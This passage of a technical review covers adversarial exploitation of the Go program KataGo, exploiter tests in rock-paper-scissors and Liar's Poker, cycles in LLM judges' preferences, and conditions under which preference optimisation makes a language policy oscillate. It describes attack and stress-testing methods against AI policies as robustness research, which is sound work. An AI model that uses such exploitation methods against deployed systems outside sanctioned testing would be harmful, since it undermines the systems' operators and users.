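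| Nine-round arms race | Newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Newly trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. In February 2024, Wu added examples of this attack and of the December 2023 cyclic attack to KataGo's training. The May 2024 network had trained on both but still lost more than half its games to the next cyclic adversary.

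The arms race comes closest to testing whether beating a whole pool makes a policy hard to exploit. With at least 16 visits, each defender usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. The final defender had therefore beaten the original adversary and its eight successors. A ninth successor then beat it in 42% of games at 65,536 visits, after training with about a quarter of the defender's total computation. A separate adversary that had never played the intermediate defenders needed less than 5% of the defender's computation to learn an attack, though the attack nearly stopped working once the defender searched more. The defence made attacks require more computation but did not prevent them.

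These figures are from 2024, and KataGo has kept training since. In July 2026, the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, and the deciding game was a quiet contest over territory. The result reflects playing strength under a handicap and doesn't show whether KataGo still has the cyclic weakness.

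### Self-play, architecture or coverage?

Wu guessed early on that the network itself was at fault. A group of stones survives only while it has *liberties*, which are empty points next to it. As information passes from point to point round a loop, the network may not detect that the information has returned to its starting point. It would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as safe.

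The evidence is mostly against convolution as the cause. In the discussion below *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, the researchers said that convolutional networks with a wider field of view did no better, but they had trained those networks on KataGo's old games, which makes the result harder to interpret. The vision transformer is a better test because it was trained only on its own games. Even the original adversary, which had not been trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause, though they say a much deeper transformer might avoid the problem.

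Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining explanation. A policy that only meets an opponent with the same strength and the same way of playing has little incentive to explore. If each side wrongly evaluates looped groups as safe, neither will try to capture one. But this explanation was reached by elimination, and the fault could still lie in how neural networks generalise. Tseng and colleagues suggest PSRO as a possible remedy but didn't test it on Go.

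In a later comment on the LessWrong version of *Beyond the Board*, Wu argues that looped groups arise too rarely in self-play for the network to learn them well. They also come in an enormous number of varieties, depending on the size of the loop, what is inside it, and how many liberties each group has. Any one adversary probably settles on one or two varieties that work, so training on those doesn't teach the network to handle the others.

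This explanation fits the arms race best, since the successful attacks were nearly all variations on the same theme. It is also compatible with blaming self-play, because self-play determines which positions the network sees. But coverage can't fully explain the failure, since people learn to defend looped groups from a few examples, while KataGo had many and still didn't learn the general idea. The gift attack looks like a separate failure to generalise. According to Wu, the rule against repetition almost never matters in ordinary games, and the network's predictions in these positions don't change when the rule does.

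### Forty-three bots and a simple game

Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, proposed a test that also measures average performance and exploitability separately, but in a much simpler game than Go. Two players play 1,000 rounds of rock, paper, scissors, scoring 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. The opponents are 43 bots from programming competitions held in the early 2000s. Some always play rock, and others look for patterns in the moves so far.

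An agent's *population return* is its average score against a randomly chosen bot. Its *within-population exploitability* is how much it loses to the bot that does best against it. The aggregate score is population return minus within-population exploitability. A player who chooses at random scores about zero on both. Phasenbott, one of the competition entries, has a high return of 232 but loses 112 to the bot that does best against it.

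Within-population exploitability measures how much a bot loses to its toughest opponent in a pool, so it can miss stronger exploiters outside the pool. To see how much it misses, Lanctot and colleagues trained eight reinforcement learning exploiters against each bot and took the best result. On average, the bots lost 316 points to their toughest opponent in the pool and 420 to the best trained exploiter. They considered the pool measure close enough to use from then on, so every exploitability figure for the agents below is a worst result against known bots.

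High returns against the pool also carried over only partly to new opponents. An agent trained against all the bots reached a return of about 220. When Lanctot and colleagues trained it on 33 bots and tested it on the other ten, its return was 120 to 130.

Language models do surprisingly well at this game without any training on it. Lanctot and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the history of moves and played whatever beat its prediction of the opponent's next move. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated this with Gemma 3, a newer family of open models. They also ran the PSRO loop with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing each new policy as a program. They gave the model the programs in the current equilibrium mixture, and it wrote one to beat them. In the *refined* version, the model rewrote a program up to ten times if it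 lost to the mixture.

| Agent | Population return | Loss to worst bot | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg, the best bot | 288 | 4 | 285 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 201 | 46 | 155 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 193 | 67 | 126 |
| Refined programs, model sees top five opponents | 160 | 38 | 122 |
| Refined programs, model sees all opponents in the mixture | 168 | 83 | 85 |
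| Refined programs, model sees only opponents above a minimum share | 57 | 183 | −126 |
| Programs from evolutionary search | 51 | 25 | 25 |
| Programs written with no view of opponents | 135 | 614 | −479 |
| PSRO with reinforcement learning | −109 | 423 | −532 |

The three refined versions differ only in which opponents' code the model saw. Hennes and colleagues think that the equilibrium often puts nearly all its weight on the newest program, so showing the model only opponents above a minimum share of the weight leaves just one. The model then writes a narrow program that beats this opponent but is brittle against the rest. Showing it the five most heavily weighted opponents gives it a more varied target. Training against the latest copy causes the same problem, which this method's guarantee is meant to prevent when best responses are exact.

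The comparison is suggestive at best. Hennes and colleagues call their explanation plausible but didn't test it by varying the number of opponents directly. Results differed widely among the five runs of each version. When the model was given descriptions of the opponents instead of their code, the order reversed, with −44 for the top five and −26 for the minimum share.

Among the program-writing methods, evolutionary search with a language model making the mutations had the smallest worst-case loss but a low return. Hennes and colleagues attribute the low return to the objective, which rewards programs for beating the strong opponents in the equilibrium mixture and gives no credit for taking points from weak ones.

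### What an exploiter test needs

The target has to stay frozen. If it keeps learning, the exploiter's win rate may fall only because the target has adapted to this one attack, as KataGo had by May 2023. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) follows a similar principle for language models. It scores a trained defender on fixed adversarial prompts and, separately, against attacks that adapt to it.

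Reports should also state the exploiter's training budget, because an exploiter's failure to beat a policy means little unless readers know how much training it had. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) describe Solly, an agent that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which players bid on the digits in everyone's hands. In the two-player game, Solly won 60% of hands against GPT-4.1 and 55% against o3, two OpenAI models. They then trained one exploiter for each seat at the table, for a million steps each, against a frozen Solly, which won only 44% of 1,000 hands against them. As a check, they tried a larger exploiter network, which did no better, but they still call the result a lower bound on Solly's exploitability.

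Training one exploiter isn't enough to show that a policy is hard to exploit, because the policy will look safe if the training run gets stuck. In the Go arms race, three of the nine adversaries did poorly against the defenders they had trained to beat. Those defenders seemed robust until the last adversary beat them all. Training exploiters from different random seeds and starting points helps. Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack by starting from an early adversary that had not yet learned to attack loops.

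Finally, to know whether a weakness matters, someone has to check why the exploiter wins and whether the attack works under the conditions in which people use the policy. An exploiter could win simply by being a better player, which would be little evidence of any particular flaw. Wang and colleagues ruled this out by showing that their adversaries lose to amateurs. The passing trick worked only against KataGo with little or no search, and one hand-written rule stopped it. The cyclic attack worked at search levels far beyond normal play, and people could learn to carry it out themselves.

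## Are comparisons between language model outputs intransitive?

A language policy can cycle like a rock-paper-scissors player only if its judge sometimes prefers answer A to B, B to C and C to A. The key question is therefore how often judges do this.

### Cycles among answers, models and people

Majority votes can form a cycle even when no voter has cyclic preferences. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in 1785, and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces the observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections. Suppose three voters rank three answers as follows.

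| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each answer therefore beats the next by two votes to one, although every voter has a consistent ranking.

A panel of model judges could produce a cycle in the same way. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Haiku play 20 historical figures and judge answers by one written definition of kindness. The personas' interpretations of the definition ranged from secular to religious. Chang and colleagues didn't count cycles, but their judges weighed the same criteria differently, as Condorcet's example requires.

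The table also works with prompts in place of voters. If model A gives the best answer to prompt 1, model B to prompt 2 and model C to prompt 3, and the other places are as the table shows, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two prompts out of three. But a policy can escape this cycle by giving A's answer to prompt 1, B's to prompt 2 and C's to prompt 3, because it then never loses to any of the three models.

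There is no such escape when several answers to the same prompt form a cycle, unless some other answer beats them all. These cycles matter more for training, and they may not show up in win rates between whole models. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A on half the prompts, and has the opposite preferences on the other half, each model wins 50% of its comparisons with each of the others.

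### Cyclic verdicts on AlpacaEval

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for both kinds of cycle on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that normally ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to a fixed baseline model's. Xu and colleagues had two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, compare the answers of 20 models. Each judge saw every pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged its preferences. They then counted the prompts on which the verdicts about three models' answers were intransitive.

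| Models compared | Gaps in overall strength | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | Large, large | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | Small, large | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | Large, small | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 | Small, small | 8.5% | 20.9% |

Three coin flips would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo was therefore not much more consistent than chance, and the gaps between the models had little effect on how often it produced cycles. GPT-4-Turbo produced far fewer cycles, but about twice as many among three nearly equal models as among three very unequal ones. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in trios drawn from all 20 models.

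Part of the cause is position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. On more than 96% of prompts, swapping the order of the answers changed GPT-3.5-Turbo's preference in at least one of the three comparisons. GPT-4-Turbo's cycles were also much more common on prompts where this happened. Some cycles remained on prompts where the order made no difference, and Xu and colleagues attribute these to the judge's underlying criteria.

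The closest thing to a measure of how much intransitivity comes from position bias is the effect of judging each pair in both orders instead of in one random order. This removed between 17% and 44% of GPT-4-Turbo's intransitive cases. It slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's, because averaging that judge's two contradictory verdicts often produced a near tie.

Changing the judge's instructions helped less. A checklist reduced cycles slightly. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more cycles. Allowing ties increased both position bias and cycles, so rewards with a separate score for ties, like the one used to train MiniMax-M1, may contain more cycles than rewards based on forced choices.

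### Rankings that depend on the baseline

Xu and colleagues found no cycles between whole models when GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair of outputs in both orders, and a few when it judged them in a single random order. Even without cycles, the ranking depended on the baseline. When they ranked the 20 models using each in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models had the same position in any two rankings.

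The win rates also departed from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a single score. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were evenly matched, and GPT-4o won 68% of comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Xu and colleagues call such departures *soft* non-transitivity.

Both results can occur even if the judge's preferences are transitive on every prompt. Suppose model A is better than model B at coding, B is better than A at writing, and the benchmark contains equal numbers of both tasks. If the baseline is between A and B at coding and worse than both at writing, A beats it on every prompt and B beats it on only half, so A ranks first. If the baseline is instead between them at writing and worse than both at coding, B ranks first.

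Baseline dependence is therefore weak evidence of cycles, but still a problem for anyone who relies on one comparator. Xu and colleagues propose a *round-robin* tournament, in which every model is compared with every other and a Bradley–Terry model turns the results into one ranking. They compared the rankings with those from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers.

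| Method | Correction for answer length | Spearman correlation with human ranking | Kendall correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | No | 81.4% | 63.2% |
| Round-robin | No | 85.4% | 68.4% |
| Fixed baseline | Yes | 95.0% | 82.1% |
| Round-robin | Yes | 96.4% | 86.3% |

Kendall's measure counts how many pairs of models two rankings place in the same order. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so the rise from 82.1% to 86.3% means that the number of pairs ordered differently from the human ranking fell from 17 to 13. Correcting for the judge's preference for long answers made a much larger difference than the tournament did.

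In a round-robin, a model joining a leaderboard of 20 would need 19 sets of comparisons. Xu and colleagues also tried a method that needs fewer, based on Swiss tournaments, where players meet opponents with similar records. It estimates the new model's strength after each match and uses the estimate to choose the next opponent, much like a binary search. This takes about five matches for a leaderboard of 20, and the rankings were almost as accurate as a round-robin's.

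### Newer measurements count different things

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested judges on questions that need long explanatory answers, from sources such as Reddit, Stack Exchange and Chatbot Arena. Each judge compared each pair of answers three times, and the majority verdict counted. Transitivity failed in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash.

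These rates are not directly comparable with those from AlpacaEval. Jahan and colleagues excluded a trio as untestable if one answer had already won both of its comparisons, because the third comparison could not then complete a cycle. This exclusion raises the rate of cycles.

The three judges predicted which answer people preferred with almost the same accuracy, between 68% and 69%. So one judge can produce three times as many cycles as another and still agree with people about as often. The order of the answers probably explains some of the difference in cycles. When Jahan and colleagues swapped the answers, accuracy fell by about two percentage points for Gemini and Llama but hardly changed for GPT-4o.

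In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a much larger figure, with non-transitivity reaching 68% when Qwen2.5-Max was the judge. This is the share of answers involved in at least one cycle, not the share of trios that are cyclic. They also recorded a tie whenever swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict, and let cycles pass through ties. If A beats B, while B ties with C and C ties with A, all three answers count as part of a cycle. The figure therefore includes a great deal of position bias.

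Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, studied judges that rank people rather than answers. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters compared households needing housing and patients arriving at an emergency department, and the researchers counted *circular triads*, meaning cycles of three. Their measure of consistency, which dates from work by Kendall and Smith, is

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

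where $T$ is the number of circular triads and $T_{\max}$ is the largest number possible. Thirty cases make 4,060 trios, of which at most 1,120 can be circular at once. As the number of cases grows, the largest possible share approaches one quarter.

Pokharel and colleagues found that the share of circular triads stayed roughly level as they included more cases. They contrast this with a Bradley–Terry model whose items are evenly spaced in quality, where the share falls towards zero because most triads in a long list contain items that are far apart and easy to rank.

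This contrast is not good evidence against ordinary noise, because the smaller groups in the experiment were random samples of the larger one. A random sample has, on average, the same share of circular triads as the full set, whatever produced the verdicts. The share would fall only if the added cases widened the range of quality.

Llama produced the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but Qwen, which produced the most on three of them, gave the most similar rankings when the researchers repeated the whole process. A judge can produce many cycles and still give stable rankings, so stable rankings are not evidence that the underlying comparisons are transitive.

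### Several orderings in one model, and in people

Most studies treat cycles as random errors around a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues tested that assumption with seven open models and four tasks. The models compared jokes, people to sacrifice in the *Moral Machine* (a set of dilemmas about a runaway car), the populations of US cities, and the half-lives of isotopes. Each task had 50 items, and every model judged every pair many times, with four prompt wordings and the items shown in both orders.

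The choices would satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity* if a single ranking plus independent noise explained them. For example, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A must beat C at least 60% of the time. Chawla and colleagues rejected this explanation for nearly every combination of model and task. The violations remained when they analysed each wording and order separately.

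This rule can fail without a cycle. If A beat C only 55% of the time, the rule would fail but A would still rank first. Some of the violations were cycles, though. The model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model contains several consistent orderings and that each answer reflects one of them, as if one of Condorcet's voters were chosen at random each time. They fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, with some extra chance of a random choice:

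$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[ \frac{\alpha_k}{2} + \frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}} \right]$$

Here $\pi_k$ is how often ordering $k$ applies, $\alpha_k$ is its chance of a coin flip, and $\theta_{ik}$ is its score for item $i$. The mixture usually predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives. But in 9 of the 28 model-task combinations, the fitted mixture had essentially one ordering, so it can't account for every violation. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that errors correlated between comparisons could look like several orderings.

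Different orderings do not always represent different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to use several orderings for city populations, which have correct answers. Two of those orderings, with a combined weight of 41%, placed Denver third among the 50 cities, while the dominant ordering placed it 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion.

Fitting the mixture to human answers from the Moral Machine gave three orderings. The largest, with a weight of 59%, favored protecting vulnerable people such as children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, favored protecting high-status people such as doctors and executives, and the third had a weight of 15%.

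This is evidence of disagreement among people, but not of cycles. If everyone always followed their own ordering, the 59% would win every majority vote and the result would be transitive. A cycle could arise only where that group was undecided, so that the minorities could decide the vote.

There is little direct evidence of how often people's preferences between language model outputs form cycles. Supporters of cyclic preference models often cite Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments, but those tested choices between options such as gambles, not written answers. Jahan and colleagues assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, but the rates of intransitivity they report are for model judges.

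### Preference models that can represent a cycle

In the general preference model, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* sets it out, the preference score for response $y$ over $y'$ is

$$s(y,y') = v^{\top} W v', \qquad W^{\top} = -W$$

where $v$ and $v'$ are the lists of numbers that represent the two responses. The condition on $W$, which makes the score change sign when the responses are swapped, is called *skew-symmetry*. A logistic function then turns the score into a probability of winning.

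With two numbers per response, $v=(a,b)$, the simplest version is

$$s(y,y') = ab' - ba'$$

If each response is a point on a circle of radius 1, the score of one response against another is the sine of the angle from the first to the second. Three responses at 0°, 120° and 240° form a cycle, because each scores 0.87 against the next and so beats it 70% of the time.

The circle can't represent a fourth response that beats all three, because all three would have to lie within the half-circle ahead of it, and three evenly spaced points never fit within a half-circle. Using more numbers to represent each response can solve this case, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that for any fixed number of them, there is some cycle for which no response can beat every member.

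The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, which the same paper proposes, adds an ordinary score to the cyclic one:

$$s(y,y') = r(y) - r(y') + v^{\top} W v'$$

In the example above, the cyclic part never exceeds 1, so a fourth response whose ordinary score is 2 higher than the others' beats each of them at least 73% of the time. The other three still form a cycle.

The researchers tested the hybrid model on artificial sets of four responses, in which three formed a cycle and the fourth beat them all. The hybrid model learned these preferences faster and more accurately than a general preference model with four numbers per response. A general preference model with two numbers per response failed to learn the cycle.

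The evidence from real preferences is less direct. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which preference models mostly have to pick the best of four answers. Where two model sizes were tested, the table shows the better result.

| Preference model | Built on Gemma 2B | Built on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General preference model | 56.40% | 70.08% |
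| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic | 57.63% | 70.95% |

The hybrid model leads the best alternative by 1.23 and 0.85 points, but picking a correct answer from four doesn't test for cycles. A model with more ways to score answers could do better simply because it ranks them more accurately.

Several details support that explanation. The cyclic part should carry no ranking information if the lists of numbers average to zero, but in the model built on Gemma they averaged about 0.13 and −0.51. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* acknowledges that this part may therefore have learned some of the ranking. Every list must also have length 1, a rule meant to keep the two parts separate, but removing it on Llama raised the larger hybrid model's accuracy to 71.25%, above every complete version. Removing other components changed accuracy by as much as 1.14 points, so a gain of about one point is hard to attribute to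 cycles. The benchmark results show that the added flexibility can be useful, but the evidence that the model represents cycles comes from the artificial data.

### Mostly noise, but noise can be repeatable

There is a good case that most of the measured cycles are judging errors, since weaker judges generally produce more of them. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) estimated the reliability of eight small judges from their comparisons alone. On a benchmark of news summaries, the judges with higher reliability estimates produced fewer cycles (correlation 0.90) and tended to agree better with human ratings (correlation 0.72).

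Removing cycles also seems to lose little information about human preferences. Yu and colleagues removed about 20% of the comparisons from a judge's training data because they conflicted with a consistent ranking. The share of answers involved in cycles fell from 64% to 51%, while the judge's agreement with people rose slightly, from 66.5% to 67.1%. If the removed comparisons had reflected real human preferences, agreement should have fallen, though a test on separate pairs isn't very sensitive to such a loss.

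The finding that cycles are most common among nearly equal answers doesn't settle the matter, because noise predicts it too. Take the earlier example that fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with win rates of 75% for A over B, 75% for B over C and 90% for A over C. If the judge compares each pair once, the chance of a cycle is

$$0.75 \times 0.75 \times 0.10 + 0.25 \times 0.25 \times 0.90 \approx 0.11$$

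That is higher than GPT-4-Turbo's worst rate, and if the three answers were equally good it would rise to 25%.

For training, however, it matters more whether an inconsistency is repeatable than whether it is an error. Random errors average out over many comparisons and leave no cycle for a policy to follow. If a judge makes the same three inconsistent choices every time, they affect the reward just as a real cyclic preference would. At least some of the reported cycles seem to be repeatable, since Xu and colleagues averaged four calls per pair, Jahan and colleagues took a majority of three, and Chawla and colleagues found more structure than independent noise could explain.

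Such cycles may also be more common in training than in benchmarks. Samples from the same policy on the same prompt are usually close in quality, as are successive versions of the policy, so many comparisons are between nearly equal answers. As the obvious faults disappear, the judge's inconsistencies could account for more of the remaining signal. This is plausible, but these studies did not test it. They compared answers from different models or people, or items such as jokes and patients, rather than samples from one policy during training.

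Repeatable cycles could move a whole policy in circles only if they ran in the same direction on many prompts. This could happen if a judge consistently preferred detailed answers to concise ones, concise answers to friendly ones, and friendly answers to detailed ones. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models, which is evidence against a strong pattern of this kind. The evidence is limited because those models differed in strength much more than neighbouring versions of one policy would, and a large difference in strength can hide a cycle.

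Exploitability also depends on how strong the preferences are. If each of three answers beats the next 52% of the time, a policy that always gives one of them has an exploitability of 0.02 within that set. At 70%, as in the example on the circle, it is 0.20. The count of cyclic verdicts is the same in both cases, so even an accurate count doesn't measure how much a policy could gain by switching answers.

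## Does a language policy cycle when it is rewarded for winning comparisons?

A judge with repeatable cycles in its verdicts can make a policy cycle. Whether it does depends on the size of each update, which answers serve as comparators, and how strongly a penalty keeps the policy near its anchor. Researchers can calculate the effects of these choices exactly in small games, but they know much less about the effects in language models. None of the works discussed here reports a language model cycling during training.

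### Alignment as a game between policies

Munos and colleagues add a penalty for leaving the anchor policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to their game between policies, an approach they call *Nash learning from human feedback*. The payoff to a player with policy $\pi$ against an opponent with policy $\pi'$ is then

$$\mathcal{P}_b(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi') - b\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + b\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

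The number $b$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each player's payoff falls as its own policy drifts from the anchor and rises as its opponent's does, so the two payoffs always add up to 1. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. When $b$ is very small, hardly any policy beats the equilibrium policy on average, but when $b$ is large, the equilibrium policy stays close to the anchor even if other policies can beat it.

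*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proposed *self-play preference optimisation*, a simple way to play this kind of game without the penalty. The policy makes several attempts at a task, and the reward for each attempt is its win rate against the others. Because the game is symmetric, the method needs to train only one policy, just as fictitious play needs only one archive in a symmetric game.

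Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of all the policies from training approaches the equilibrium. As with fictitious play, this guarantee doesn't cover the last policy. If one option beats all the others by a large enough margin, the average converges faster, and there is no mixed equilibrium for the policies to cycle around. In practice, Swamy and colleagues keep whichever policy did best on validation data. This avoids storing and mixing many policies, but the theorem doesn't cover a policy chosen this way.

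### An illustration with three styles of answer

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a judge prefers detailed answers to concise ones 60% of the time, concise to friendly ones 60% of the time, and friendly to detailed ones 60% of the time. The anchor uses each style a third of the time. In each round, the trainer measures how often each style $y$ beats the current policy $\pi_t$ and updates the log-probabilities:

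$$\log \pi_{t+1}(y) = (1-hb)\log \pi_t(y) + hb \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + h\,\mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi_t) + \text{constant}$$

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The step size $h$ controls how strongly win rates affect the policy. With $h = 5$, if one style's win rate is ten points higher than another's, the reward raises its odds relative to the other style by 65%.

At equilibrium, the policy uses each style a third of the time. Let $x_D$, $x_C$ and $x_F$ be small deviations of the three log-probabilities from their equilibrium values, adding up to zero. The share of detailed answers is then about $\tfrac13(1+x_D)$, and the same goes for the others. Detailed answers beat concise ones and lose to friendly ones, so their win rate against the policy is

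$$\tfrac12 + 0.1\cdot\tfrac13\,(x_C - x_F)$$

This doesn't depend on $x_D$. If the three deviations are plotted as a point on a plane, with the equilibrium at the centre, the reward pushes the point at right angles to the line joining it to the centre. The length of the push is $hw$ times the distance from the centre, where $w = 0.1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.058$. Meanwhile the penalty pulls the point straight inward and multiplies the distance by $1-hb$. By Pythagoras, one update multiplies the distance by

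$$\sqrt{(1-hb)^2 + h^2w^2}$$

This is less than 1, so that the policy spirals in, only if $h(b^2+w^2) < 2b$.

| Penalty $b$ | Step size $h$ | Distance after one update | Path near the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | × 0.993 | Spirals in |
| 0.01 | 10 | × 1.069 | Spirals out |
| 0 | 1 | × 1.002 | Spirals out slowly |
| 0 | 5 | × 1.041 | Spirals out |

Without a penalty, the policy moves outward at any step size, as it does under the multiplicative weights update. With a penalty of $b = 0.01$, it moves outward only when the step size exceeds about 5.8.

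The outward spiral at $h = 10$ stops short of the edge because the pull of the penalty keeps growing with distance, while the win rates must stay between 40% and 60%. Repeating the update many times gives a loop on which each style's share swings between about 5% and 75%, with a lap roughly every 14 updates. Readers would easily notice these changes of style, but exploitability would stay low. A best response beats the policy only 54% to 57% of the time, since no style beats another more than 60% of the time.

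The strength of the cycle matters as much as the training settings. If each style beat the next only 51% of the time, $w$ would be 0.006, smaller than the penalty of 0.01, and the policy would spiral in at any step size up to $1/b$, or 100. A step size of 100 means re-optimising the policy completely against its latest version in every round.

### Fresh comparators and moving anchors

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove a more general version of this stability rule. They study *identity preference optimisation*, or IPO, which maximises the policy's win rate against a set of comparators minus a penalty for leaving an anchor. Developers often run such methods in rounds, using the latest model to generate new answers for comparison and sometimes also making it the new anchor. With step size $h$, one round gives

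$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\,\exp\!\left(h\,\mathcal{P}(y \succ q_t)\right), \qquad q_t = \lambda \pi_t + (1-\lambda)\pi_0$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of comparators that come from the current policy, and the rest come from a fixed source $\pi_0$. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how closely the anchor follows the policy. At $\alpha = 0$ the anchor never moves, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is always the latest policy.

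For three responses that beat one another in a cycle with probability $\tfrac12 + a$, and with a uniform anchor and fixed source, Chen and colleagues prove that the policy oscillates and never settles if

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2h^2\lambda^2}{3} > 1$$

Setting $\alpha = 1-hb$, $\lambda = 1$ and $a = 0.1$ gives the rule from the illustration. If the anchor always follows the policy ($\alpha = 1$) and some comparators come from the current policy, then any cycle causes oscillation, however weak the cycle and however small the step.

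Using older or outside answers as comparators helps prevent cycling. In the illustration with $h = 10$ and $b = 0.01$, the policy stops spiralling outward once a quarter of its comparators come from a fixed, even mixture of the three styles. A fixed anchor also helps, but only if the penalty is strong enough. With a fixed anchor, if a team fully re-optimises the policy against its latest answers in each round, a 60:40 cycle makes the policy oscillate whenever $b$ is below 0.058.

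Chen and colleagues also prove a condition under which training converges for any preferences and from any starting point. This condition is very conservative. In the illustration with $b = 0.01$, it guarantees convergence only if less than 12% of the comparators come from the current policy, whereas the local rule allows all of them to come from it if $h$ is 5.

A policy can settle and still be easy to beat. If every comparator is a detailed answer and the penalty is small, the policy settles on friendly answers and overfits to those comparators, like a rock-paper-scissors policy trained only against rock. The mix of fixed and fresh comparators therefore matters for exploitability as well as stability.

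The same settings cause a different problem when the judge's preferences form a ranking. Chen and colleagues call a ranking *strongly transitive* if, whenever A is preferred to B and B to C, the preference for A over C is at least as strong as either of the other two. Under slightly stricter conditions, an anchor that always follows the policy makes the policy less varied in every round, until it gives only the top response. With a partly fixed anchor, the policy keeps some variety, but larger steps and more comparators from the current policy reduce how much. Chen and colleagues also find both oscillation and collapse in direct preference optimisation, a related method.

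### Methods whose last policy settles

Deploying an average of past policies is impractical for large language models, so several groups have designed updates whose last iterate converges. In *Nash-MD*, the method of Munos and colleagues, the policy plays against a blend of itself and the anchor, formed from a weighted average of their log-probabilities. They prove that if the step size shrinks on a set schedule, the KL divergence between the equilibrium of the penalised game and the policy is at most $8/(b^2(T+1))$ after $T$ updates.

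With $b = 0.01$, that bound guarantees a distance below 0.01 only after about 8 million updates. Convergence may be much faster in practice, but the shrinking steps matter. With $h$ held at 10 in the illustration, blending in the anchor slows the outward spiral but does not reverse it.

The *extragradient* method updates a policy against an estimate of its opponent's next policy. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) first makes a trial update to get a temporary policy, then returns to the original policy and updates it using win rates against the temporary one. Ordinary self-play uses win rates against the opponent's current policy, which moves the policy along a tangent to the cycle and so outward. Using the estimated next policy instead turns the update back towards the centre.

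*Proximal-point* methods compare the new policy with itself. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) add a second penalty that pulls the policy towards its previous version. They then search for the equilibrium of the game with both penalties, using ordinary self-play, which the extra penalty makes stable. That equilibrium becomes the next policy, and the process repeats.

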